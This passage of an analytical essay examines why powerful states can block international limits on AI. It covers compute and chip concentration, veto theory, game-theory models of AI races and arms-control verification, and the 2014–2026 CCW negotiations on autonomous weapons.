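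*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines the power a state gets from its position in global networks. Networks for money, data and goods tend to develop hubs that carry much of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from the hub (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran that applied even to foreign firms with no American presence. The sanctions mattered largely because those firms could not easily do without the American financial system.

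A state that has the hub also needs domestic institutions that let it use the hub. Farrell and Newman show this by comparing financial messaging with the internet. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both monitor the network and cut other countries off from it. On the internet, the United States could monitor because its law let it make companies hand over data, but it had no institutions for cutting other countries off. For chips, it has an export licensing system that serves this purpose.

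### Three ways to block a rule

The veto players described in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) can get their power from a constitution. *Veto Players* (Gehlbach) notes that they can also get it from the political process, as a party does when it joins a governing coalition. In veto player theory, adding a veto player never makes change easier, and makes it harder only if the new player wants something different from the others.

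The theory describes political systems in which a decision takes effect once the veto players agree. In international politics, however, a state can lose the vote and still defeat the rule, so it helps to separate three kinds of blocking.

| Kind of block | Who has it | What it stops | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal veto | The five permanent members of the Security Council | A binding decision by the Council | An amendment to the UN Charter, which all five would have to ratify |
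| Objection under a consensus rule | Any participating state | A decision by that conference | Majority voting, or a move to another forum |
| Capability veto | A state with a large enough share of the capability | The rule's practical effect | The state's consent, or the loss or spread of its capability |

A capability veto is a holder's power to make a rule ineffective by staying outside it. Unlike the other two vetoes, it comes in degrees. A state with 2 per cent of the world's AI computing power could annoy the parties to a treaty but probably not defeat it. The three vetoes also belong to different states. France and the United Kingdom have a formal veto but only a small part of frontier AI, while Israel is an important holder of autonomous weapons but has no permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

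Even if the five permanent members of the Security Council gave up their vetoes and the CCW adopted majority voting, the United States could still obstruct limits on AI. The Council could order every country to stop training AI systems above a certain size until international inspectors had examined them, and the UN Charter would bind the United States even if it voted against the order. But the data centres are in Virginia and Texas, and the inspectors would need American visas and access to the sites. If the United States refused, the other members could impose sanctions, though many of them rent computing from American companies and would be risking their own supply. The CCW majority would have even less leverage, since its new treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind a state that declined to join.

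The reforms would not change who has the computing power, but a binding order would give American courts, voters and allies an argument they now lack, and smaller holders might obey it.

### Who has the computing power

Estimates of how computing power is distributed are rough because companies and governments keep much of the information secret. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the performance in its data set of large AI computing clusters, and China about 15 per cent. The data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total, and Chinese clusters are especially hard to count, so the true gap may be smaller.

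Developers are nearly as concentrated. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and 3 from European ones. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier". Among frontier developers, Risse's *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* names only American companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta) and Chinese ones (Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei). Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned.

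Ereli reports that private investment in American AI was 8.7 times China's in 2023. The 2025 AI Index puts the ratio at almost 12 for 2024, when American companies received 109 billion dollars. These figures leave out China's large state funding, but they still show how much other countries would have to invest to catch up. India has budgeted 1.25 billion dollars for a national computing programme, about 1 per cent of what private investors put into American AI in 2024.

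The chips come from a long supply chain with very few companies at each step. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to manufacture more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. The American company Nvidia designs processors for AI and has an estimated 88 per cent of that market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power, and together have over 60 per cent of the cloud market. Ereli takes these numbers from publications of 2022 to 2024, so the exact shares have probably changed.

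No government has the whole chip supply chain on its own territory, so the United States uses law and pressure to control parts of it abroad. It claims authority over many foreign-made chips because the factories use American equipment and software, and it persuaded the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. China has responded by making its own chips, which Huawei designs and SMIC manufactures. China also has a chokepoint. It refines around nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, which many electronics makers need, and it restricted exports of several in 2025.

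China is weaker than the United States along most of this chain, but that weakens its capability veto only slightly, because a state needs far less power to refuse a rule than to impose one. A state must control hubs that others cannot avoid in order to impose limits on them, but it can refuse limits on itself if it has enough chips, engineers and electricity at home to keep developing AI.

### Whether the holders are states or firms

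Defining holders as states looks outdated when companies build nearly all the important systems. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, contrasts AI with the internet, which began in 1969 as a Defense Department project and kept its publicly designed foundations after private firms arrived. Private laboratories built the foundations of today's AI, and industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models released in 2024. Kim argues that governments have therefore lost influence over the technology and a clear view of where it is going.

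She also gives a reason to think governments are not powerless. When genetically modified crops appeared in the 1990s, governments decided which crops could enter the food supply, on what conditions, and who had to show that they were safe, all without building rival laboratories. A state can set terms for a technology it does not own, provided the owners are within its jurisdiction.

In China, the state plainly has power over AI developers. Risse describes the country's regional innovation zones as experiments that the central authorities permit and can redirect when political priorities change. A Chinese developer might delay complying, but it could hardly refuse the party outright for long.

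American companies have more room to refuse. When Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after its employees protested, the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. In 2016 Apple resisted a court order to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, and the FBI dropped the case after it paid someone else for a way to unlock it. The government found alternatives to both companies, but a developer far ahead of its rivals would be harder to replace, so the government would have to negotiate with it or compel it.

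A president's signature on a treaty achieves less if a firm can refuse its own government. The treaty would bind the United States, but the company would answer to American law, so Congress would usually have to pass an act to carry out the treaty. Companies that can block such an act through lobbying and campaign money become veto players of the kind that arise from the political process. An agreement between two governments would then also require several companies to consent or be defeated.

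Open defiance by companies is probably the rarer problem, because a company seldom has to refuse a government that wants it to grow. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, draws on Strange and on Farrell and Newman to argue that states often prefer relying on powerful companies to constraining them, because the companies add to national power. It therefore makes sense to keep treating states as the holders of the veto, and firms as one of the main influences on what those states want.

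### Whether concentration makes agreement easier

Much of this evidence can support the opposite conclusion. If two countries have most of the capability, only two have to agree, which should be easier than getting the consent of 193. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Large groups often fail to provide things that would benefit all their members, because each member hopes that the others will pay. Olson called a group "privileged" if the benefit is worth more to at least one member than the whole cost of providing it. The United States would build a warning system that costs 10 billion dollars and is worth 15 billion to it, even if no other country contributed.

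Scholars of international relations applied this reasoning to great powers and called the result hegemonic stability theory. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, summarizes it as the view that strong international regimes develop more easily when power is concentrated in one dominant state. The standard examples are Britain in the late nineteenth century and the United States after 1945, both dominant when world trade was relatively open.

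*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguishes a benevolent strand of the theory from a coercive one. A benevolent hegemon provides a benefit and lets smaller states enjoy it without contributing, while a coercive one makes them contribute. Snidal argued that both strands assume that the issue concerns a public good, from which nobody can be excluded, and that states cannot organise collective action without a dominant leader. He thought that a small group of large states might well cooperate if each gained from doing so, even if other states benefited without contributing. *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (Gowa, 1989) reports that other critics doubted whether free trade was a public good.

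Protection from an AI system that escapes human control would be a public good, since no country could keep the benefit to itself. A lead over rivals is the opposite, because it is worth having only if others lack it. The United States could fund published safety research on its own, and Olson's condition might well hold there. Restraint is different because the United States would also be giving up its lead, which a rival could take while it held back. Neither holder can bring about worldwide restraint alone, so the group is not privileged in Olson's sense. It might still be one of Snidal's small groups, depending on how each side ranks mutual restraint against winning.

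In Tsebelis's theory, the distance between veto players' aims can matter as much as the number of players, so thirty governments with similar aims may agree sooner than two that distrust each other.

The objection is right that concentration helps enforce rules that the holders of the technology want. If Washington and Beijing wanted a limit on AI training, they would have only a handful of companies and some very large data centres to watch, and they could deny chips to countries that stayed out. This would resemble the coercive strand of the theory, and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty was also a bargain led by powerful states. But concentration makes a rule that the holders don't want harder to enforce, because the states in favour have so little of the technology to withhold.

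### What would outlast a change of government

The location of the data centres, the dependence on ASML and TSMC, and the principle that a treaty binds only states that consent to it count as structural because they would all remain after a change of president. They are not permanent, however. Ereli notes that Chinese models came close to frontier performance in late 2024 and early 2025 at a fraction of Western training costs. If that continues, holding a large share of the world's chips will give less control than it does now.

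A government can change how it uses its position within days. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the federal government. Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Earlier that month, Biden's administration had published a rule sorting countries into three tiers of access to American chips. Trump withdrew it in May and began to bargain with countries individually. Both presidents still assumed that the United States could grant or withhold access to the chips.

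American votes on autonomous weapons show a similar mixture. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution in 2024, under Biden, and against its successor in 2026, under Trump. Both administrations opposed negotiating a binding treaty, which suggests that this opposition doesn't depend only on one administration's views, though two presidents are a small sample.

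## Coordination failure and refusal compared as games

A government may vote against a treaty on autonomous weapons because it wants the weapons whatever other countries do, or because it is willing to give them up but doubts that its rivals would do the same. Good inspections might win over the second government but would not sway the first. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to tell these cases apart and to work out when more concern about a danger changes what a government does.

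### Three games

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the American research institute RAND, developed the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In it, the police question two suspects separately. Betrayal is a dominant strategy, meaning that each suspect does better by betraying the other whether or not the other stays silent. Yet both would be better off if both stayed silent. In the arms race version, each power builds even if it is certain that its rival will hold back, because a rival that holds back is easier to overtake. More trust therefore doesn't help. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for building or the threat of retaliation later.

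In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains, and prefers to build if the other builds. It is also called a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where neither side gains by changing only its own choice. Both hunters would rather have the stag, but a hunter who isn't sure of his partner goes after a rabbit. If both do this, they end up worse off only because neither could rely on the other, which is a coordination failure.

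The political scientist Lisa Martin added games in which the two sides' interests are lopsided, which she called suasion games. In her main case, a strong state cooperates whatever the others do, like the member of Olson's privileged group who would provide the good alone, and weaker states take advantage. The reverse case matters more for AI. There the strong state does not want to cooperate, and the weaker ones must persuade it with a threat or an offer, perhaps on an unrelated issue. Martin (1992) argues in *Interests, power, and multilateralism* that multilateral institutions are a workable solution to coordination problems but not to collaboration problems, where each state is tempted to cheat. On that view, a new UN forum would be more useful for helping hesitant powers than for dealing with one determined to refuse.

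### A worked example

The following example is invented for illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Two powers each decide whether to build a dangerous AI system or to restrain themselves. If both restrain themselves, each gets 0. If both build, each suffers a harm *h* and so gets −*h*. If only one builds, it gains an advantage *a*, the other loses *a*, and both suffer a fraction *q* of the harm, so the builder gets *a* − *qh* and the other gets −*a* − *qh*. Here *q* is 0.8, meaning that one builder causes four-fifths of the harm that two would. The value of *h* is the harm as a government perceives it, so it rises when that government becomes more concerned.

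Suppose *a* is 3. If a power expects its rival to hold back, it gets 0 by holding back too and 3 − 0.8*h* by building, so it builds if *h* is below 3.75. If it expects its rival to build, it gets −*h* by building too and −3 − 0.8*h* by holding back, so it builds if *h* is below 15. These two thresholds separate three situations.

| Perceived harm | Both restrain | Build alone | Restrain alone | Both build | Result |
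|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 2 | 0 | 1.4 | −4.6 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *h* = 10 | 0 | −5 | −11 | −10 | Assurance game |
| *h* = 20 | 0 | −13 | −19 | −20 | Restraint, whatever the other does |

More concern can therefore change the outcome, but its effect is uneven. A government that raises its estimate of the harm from 2 to 3.5, a 75 per cent increase, still builds. Between 3.75 and 15, more concern reduces how much a government needs to trust its rival before restraining itself. At *h* = 5, it should do so only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also show restraint is above two in three. At *h* = 10, a chance of one in six is enough.

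Mutual restraint requires both governments to be worried about the harm. If one puts the harm at 2 and the other at 10, the first builds whatever the other does. The second then builds too, because its payoff is −10 if it builds and −11 if it doesn't.

The type of game depends only on the ratio of harm (*h*) to advantage (*a*). It is a prisoner's dilemma while *h* is less than 1.25 times *a*, and restraint becomes the best choice in every case once *h* is more than five times *a*. If a president comes to believe that advanced AI is twice as dangerous as previously thought, and also twice as valuable to whoever gets it first, the game does not change.

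The value of *q* determines whether fear alone could make restraint the best reply to a rival that builds. The upper threshold is *a* ÷ (1 − *q*), which is 15 here but would be 30 if *q* were 0.9. If a single builder caused the whole harm (*q* = 1), no amount of fear would be enough, because the restrained power would suffer the same disaster and lose the advantage too.

### When one power is ahead

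Now suppose one of the two is a leader that would gain 9 by building alone. Its rival would still gain only 3, because it starts from behind. Whichever was left behind would lose 9. Both estimate the harm at 10. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader restrains** | 0, 0 | −17, −5 |
| **Leader builds** | 1, −17 | −10, −10 |

The leader builds whatever the rival does, since building gets it 1 rather than 0 if the rival holds back, and −10 rather than −17 if the rival builds. The rival would have held back if the leader had, but since the leader builds, the rival does too, and both end up at −10.

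Suppose 150 other states are watching, and each puts the harm at 1,000. This alone changes nothing, because the two powers' payoffs don't include the other states' fear. Those states can change the game by imposing a cost *c* on any power that builds, for example through lost trade. The leader's payoff from building alone is then 1 − *c*, so any cost above 1 makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. Mutual building remains an equilibrium until the cost exceeds 7. With a cost of 2, the leader should hold back only if it is at least five-sixths sure that the rival will, and with a cost of 4, only if it thinks the chances are at least even. Moderate outside pressure therefore turns a refusal into an assurance game, in which both powers may still build.

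This result depends on how much the leader would lose by being overtaken, and a leader with less to lose is much easier to move towards restraint. If the leader would lose only 3 instead of 9, any cost above 1 would make restraint its best choice in every case, and mutual restraint would be the only equilibrium.

The leader's own opinion matters more than that of the 150. The leader would stop wanting to build alone if it estimated the harm at more than 11.25, which is only a little above its current estimate. But at *h* = 12, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before it did so itself.

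The leader in this example would also gain from a deal, since an enforceable treaty would give it 0 instead of −10. If its rival were too weak to follow, the leader would finish with 1 and have no reason to negotiate, which is the suasion game with an unwilling strong state. Whether the United States is in that position therefore depends partly on whether its officials think China can keep up. If they believe that export controls on chips will hold China back for good, refusing looks better to them than any treaty.

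The example omits several things that matter in practice. In reality, neither power would know how large the advantage or the harm would be, or how its rival estimates them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that cannot tell whether a rival that gained a decisive advantage through AI would use it to violate the state's sovereignty. The example also ignores the possibility that a power promises restraint and builds in secret. It treats each country as a single actor, although a company can profit from building while its country loses. It also includes only two powers, as does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which acknowledges that private firms and smaller states may be players too. A third builder would weaken the case for restraint, because the original two powers could no longer prevent the harm on their own.

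### What published models assume about the harm

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses for safety while its rival continues must lose. The dilemma follows almost entirely from leaving out the shared harm of misaligned AI, which the paper excludes on the ground that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a later one.

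Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar conclusion in 2024 while accounting for the danger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his argument to dispute it. He thought governments alert enough to take the risks seriously would also realise that falling a few months behind could be permanent. In the worked example, this means that learning about AI raises *a* as well as *h*. This is a serious objection to relying on awareness, and whether it is correct depends on whether *a* or *h* rises faster.

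The post's answer is that losing control of such a system would be far worse than winning is good. In its model, the winner of the race either controls its AI or loses control of it, which is a disaster for everyone. If the disaster is as bad as winning is good, its probability must exceed 50 per cent before the race becomes an assurance game. That threshold falls to 10 per cent if the disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. One commenter objected that a leader might value winning far more than the post assumes, for instance in the hope of living much longer. The model cannot settle this, because it depends on what particular leaders value.

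People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this assumption also makes racing dangerous, because a rival that shares it has good reason to start a war to prevent that advantage. They add that a hurried project is more likely to lose control of its system. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. They assume that states act rationally and put survival first, so their conclusion is less secure if a leader is willing to gamble.

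*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), states the disagreement most clearly, using a model that allows either answer. Two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to replace human thinking at most tasks, gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of developing AGI first. Accelerating while the rival stays at the baseline therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average, before subtracting *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c* and in an assurance game if it is less. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, for example, the dividing line is *c* = 2.

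In RAND's model, both countries suffer the full harm even if only one accelerates, which corresponds to *q* = 1 in the worked example. Mutual acceleration therefore remains an equilibrium however great the harm, so no level of fear can replace trust.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some probability of AGI arriving in each round. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can last because a country that cheats can expect punishment in later rounds. AGI weakens this threat because its arrival ends the game. Cooperation is easier if AGI is probably many rounds away and the cautious programme benefits countries more in the meantime. A government that expects AGI within two years therefore has less to fear from retaliation than one that expects it in twenty.

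Other models divide the race similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares developers that are always safe with developers that are always unsafe. Mutual unsafe development is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52 per cent. Between 52 and 92 per cent, mutual safety and mutual unsafe development are both stable, and above 92 per cent only mutual safety is stable. These thresholds are high partly because an unsafe developer in this game risks only its own winnings. Root (2026), at RAND, likewise found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

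Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, used such a model to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophic loss of control. For two equal powers in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that racing is the only equilibrium if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the powers pause only if they trust each other, and above that each pauses whether or not it trusts the other.

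If the powers are unequal, then under some conditions in their model the leader pauses and the laggard races, the opposite of the worked example. The results differ because in their model the leader keeps its lead when both pause. It will probably still develop superintelligence first, more slowly and safely, so it loses little by pausing. In the worked example, mutual restraint cancels the lead. A treaty that preserved the American lead would suit Washington better than Beijing, and one that removed it would suit Beijing better, so the terms help determine which power refuses.

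Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments see the danger as increasingly serious. Their evidence includes open letters, polls, and two events from 2023: the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit and Biden's executive order. But a government gives up very little by signing a declaration, and Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Two of the paper's seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The model is useful without this evidence, but neither it nor any of the other models measures how Xi Jinping or Donald Trump rates the harm.

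### When more information makes a race more dangerous

The oldest of these models, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. All the teams feel the same enmity towards each other, which can range from indifference about who wins to seeing a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

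They compared three cases: no team knows any team's capability (including its own), each team knows only its own, and every team knows everyone's. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give disaster probabilities of 0, 33 and 42 per cent respectively. A team that doesn't know any team's capability has no particular reason to gamble, whereas one that knows it is weak does, as does a leader that can see its rival close behind.

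This information is about capability, not the danger of AI, which every team in the model already knows about. Publishing evidence that AI is dangerous would not raise the risk by this mechanism, but publishing how close each country is to the frontier might. Full disclosure isn't always the worst case. If enmity is 0.5 and capability ranges only up to 0.5, the probability of disaster is 67 per cent when all capabilities are public and 78 per cent when each team knows only its own. Complete ignorance of capabilities is still the safest, at 50 per cent, though spies and published test scores make it unlikely among real competitors.

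Less enmity always lowers the risk in this model, and more competitors usually raise it. In the first example, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk under complete ignorance from 0 to 60 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and merging projects, but they note that secrecy, which sometimes makes the race safer, can make trust harder to build.

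### Inspections that reveal too much

In an assurance game, each side needs some way to know what the other is doing, and inspections seem to provide one. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully explain why states so seldom agree to limit their arms. A state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors go anywhere. Their model implies that if inspection had no other effect, a deal would always be possible, even with imperfect inspections and however tempting it was to cheat.

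Inspectors looking for cheating also see other things. A deal must reveal enough for one side to detect cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it learns to attack or to arm more effectively. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides won't reach a deal, even when both would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

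Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would therefore have helped his enemies reach him. American officials mostly took his resistance as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman think the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting Saddam. That is too confident, since Washington wanted him gone in any case. The case still shows that a state can look guilty after it has stopped doing what it is accused of.

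Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so countries could check on each other through spies and newspapers. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have kept track of them. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have revealed how little war material it had, which the minister responsible for the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

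The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles shows that negotiators can sometimes limit how much inspections reveal while still checking compliance. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty allowed intrusive inspections but protected the most important secret sites. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor checked whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

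The three arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though they chose the cases themselves. Other scholars give more weight to domestic opposition. Vaynman also gives domestic politics a larger role in a 2026 book on arms control, arguing that uncertainty from a change of leader or unrest can push adversaries into agreements.

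Their theory predicts a severe trade-off wherever the restricted activity is small, quick, easily confused with civilian work, or located beside other secrets. Frontier AI fits most of this description. A very large data centre is hard to hide, but its purpose isn't visible from outside, and the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. An inspector with full access to the machines might also obtain the model weights and training methods, which Wilkinson and colleagues say China cannot expose. Inspection could also cause the problem that worried Armstrong and colleagues, by showing a leader that its rival had nearly caught up.

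A ban that also covered civilian systems would be easier to check, because inspectors would not have to tell civilian systems from military ones. But states would lose the civilian benefits. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) see this conflict as a dilemma for all arms control over technology with both uses. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could inspect and report only whether a state was complying, and that better sensors could reduce the need for access. They also expect open societies to reach agreements more easily with each other than with closed ones. The United States publishes far more about its AI industry than China does, so China would probably lose more from an equal right of inspection.

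### What awareness, assurance and pressure can change

Awareness can remove an obstacle only where decision-makers underrate the technology's harm relative to its advantage. It has to reach the governments of all the powers that could build the technology and raise their fear of it faster than their desire for it. A campaign that convinces Brazil and Austria but not the United States or China changes neither threshold. Within those governments, though, awareness may achieve more than is allowed by the argument that political will is not enough, since it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game and then lower the trust required.

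Political will cannot create trust between governments. Two governments that are equally frightened of AI may still both build it if neither can see what the other is doing, or if letting the other see would reveal too much. Inspections, sensors and a record of kept promises are useful in that situation, but they would not stop a leader who would build even if certain that the rival was holding back.

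Such a leader responds only to a change in its own payoffs. It may come to see the danger as greater or the lead as less valuable, or other states may penalize it for building. Only the third is fully open to outsiders, and it requires them to have something the leader wants. Even then, if the penalty only just offsets the gain from building, the leader will hold back only if it is nearly certain that its rival will too, so outsiders who impose penalties would also have to help with verification.

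A state that doesn't want a rule can blame its rivals' dishonesty, since that sounds better than admitting that it wants the weapon. One way to test that explanation is to offer the state the rule with inspections it has described as adequate. If it still refuses, distrust was probably not its main reason.

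## Autonomous weapons: a majority of states under a consensus rule

Autonomous weapons are the clearest test of whether states that have a technology can refuse limits on it, and whether they do so from interest or ignorance. Most states want binding rules on these weapons. The main opponents have given their reasons in public, and their diplomats have studied the subject for more than a decade, so ignorance explains little of their refusal.

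### From expert meetings to an agreed text

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their first informal expert meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014. Two years later they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to every party and also decides by consensus. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles. The first is that international humanitarian law, the law on how wars may be fought, applies fully to these weapons.

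The parties hold a Review Conference every five years, and the one in December 2021 was a chance to start negotiating a treaty. Sixty-eight states called for a legal instrument. Russia, India and the United States were among those against it, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*, and the conference ended without a decision to negotiate. Two years later the parties gave the experts the more limited task of formulating the "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

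In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, and by March 2026 more than 70 had said so. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reported that campaigners counted over 95 states in favour of a treaty at the Review Conference that November. These counts measure different things, so the rise looks steeper than it was. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that more than 100 countries already considered a new treaty necessary in 2023. Three years of campaigning did not add to that number, but many more governments came to accept the experts' draft as a starting point. This is growth in political will as Post and colleagues define it, because their definition requires support for a particular solution.

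The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 was less productive. They skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to the monitoring project Reaching Critical Will.

The experts adopted their text by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. It affirms that complying with the law of armed conflict requires control and human judgement, and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The experts' Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the text the following week at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an unofficial, automatic transcript of that meeting, is the best first-hand record of what governments thought of the text and wanted next.

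### What the text lost

Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported passages, according to Human Rights Watch. Earlier drafts covered all international law, including the human rights law that applies when police use force, but the final version covers only the law of armed conflict. It also no longer mentions ethics, the design and development of weapons, or their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack cannot weigh the likely harm to civilians, and investigators who cannot trace why it attacked will struggle to say who was at fault.

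Delegates at the September meeting named other provisions that the draft had lost. Ireland regretted that the text no longer required a new legal review after a state modifies a weapon, which matters because a software update can change how a weapon selects targets. Norway regretted the loss of a rule that a human must authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had wanted bans on autonomous weapons that attack people and on unpredictable ones. Both bans had broad support, but neither is in the text. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, in *Росія не зняла заперечень*, reports that American and Russian delegates also spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

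The American delegation gave a milder account of the same week. It said the group had run out of time on several questions, including how existing law applies to these weapons and when states should review modified ones. Austria blamed a few unnamed delegations for proposing fundamental changes at the last minute. Both accounts can be true, since the late changes could have used up the group's time.

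The draft therefore got weaker while the number of states ready to negotiate on it nearly doubled. Under a consensus rule, the new supporters could not outvote an objection. Without their pressure, though, Russia and the United States might have accepted no text at all.

### Where the military powers stand

Press reports from the November conference differ on which states opposed a binding treaty. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, which carries a Reuters report, names the United States, Russia and Israel. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, repeats a longer list from the Guardian that includes several American allies but not China. The table compares these reports with what delegates said in September.

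| State | What its delegate said in September 2026 | Reported position on a binding treaty in November |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | No convincing case for new restrictions; the experts' group should remain a place for discussion | Opposed |
| United States | Several more years of expert work, with more sessions and technical subgroups | Opposed, or hesitant |
| Israel | More discussion, with nothing settled about legal form | Opposed |
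| China | Continued development of rules within the CCW | Open to a protocol |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate that can win broad support | Preferred a non-binding agreement |
| France | A mandate to negotiate, or whatever else could win consensus | Preferred a non-binding agreement, or a mixture |
| Germany | Further work on a "meaningful instrument" | Preferred a non-binding agreement |
| Japan | Rules that can command consensus | Preferred a non-binding agreement |
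| South Korea | More discussion that includes all the major states | Preferred a non-binding agreement |

Russia's position was the plainest. Its delegate said that the position had not changed, that autonomous weapons had big advantages, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them. He also defended the refusal on humanitarian grounds, arguing that the weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

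In September the United States asked for time rather than rejecting a treaty outright, and in November it proposed that any negotiations last five years, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can agree a treaty in 15 months. Even if five years is an honest estimate of the technical work, delay favors states developing the weapons over states that fear them, because by the time negotiations end the weapons will be in service and harder to give up.

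China's openness to a protocol is probably real, but it seems to commit China to little. Its September statement was a few sentences long and did not say that the rules should be binding. In earlier papers China offered to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that few armies would want them. Among other things, they had to be impossible to stop once they had started. China also had no need to object in Geneva while Russia was doing so, so nobody knows what China would have accepted.

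The reports about American allies are less reliable. Antena 3 lists European and NATO states as supportive of a new protocol or open to one, but also lists Britain, France, Germany and Turkey as opponents of binding law. In September, France said it could accept a mandate to negotiate, and in November it sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding measures. France seems willing to settle for less than a treaty rather than opposed to one.

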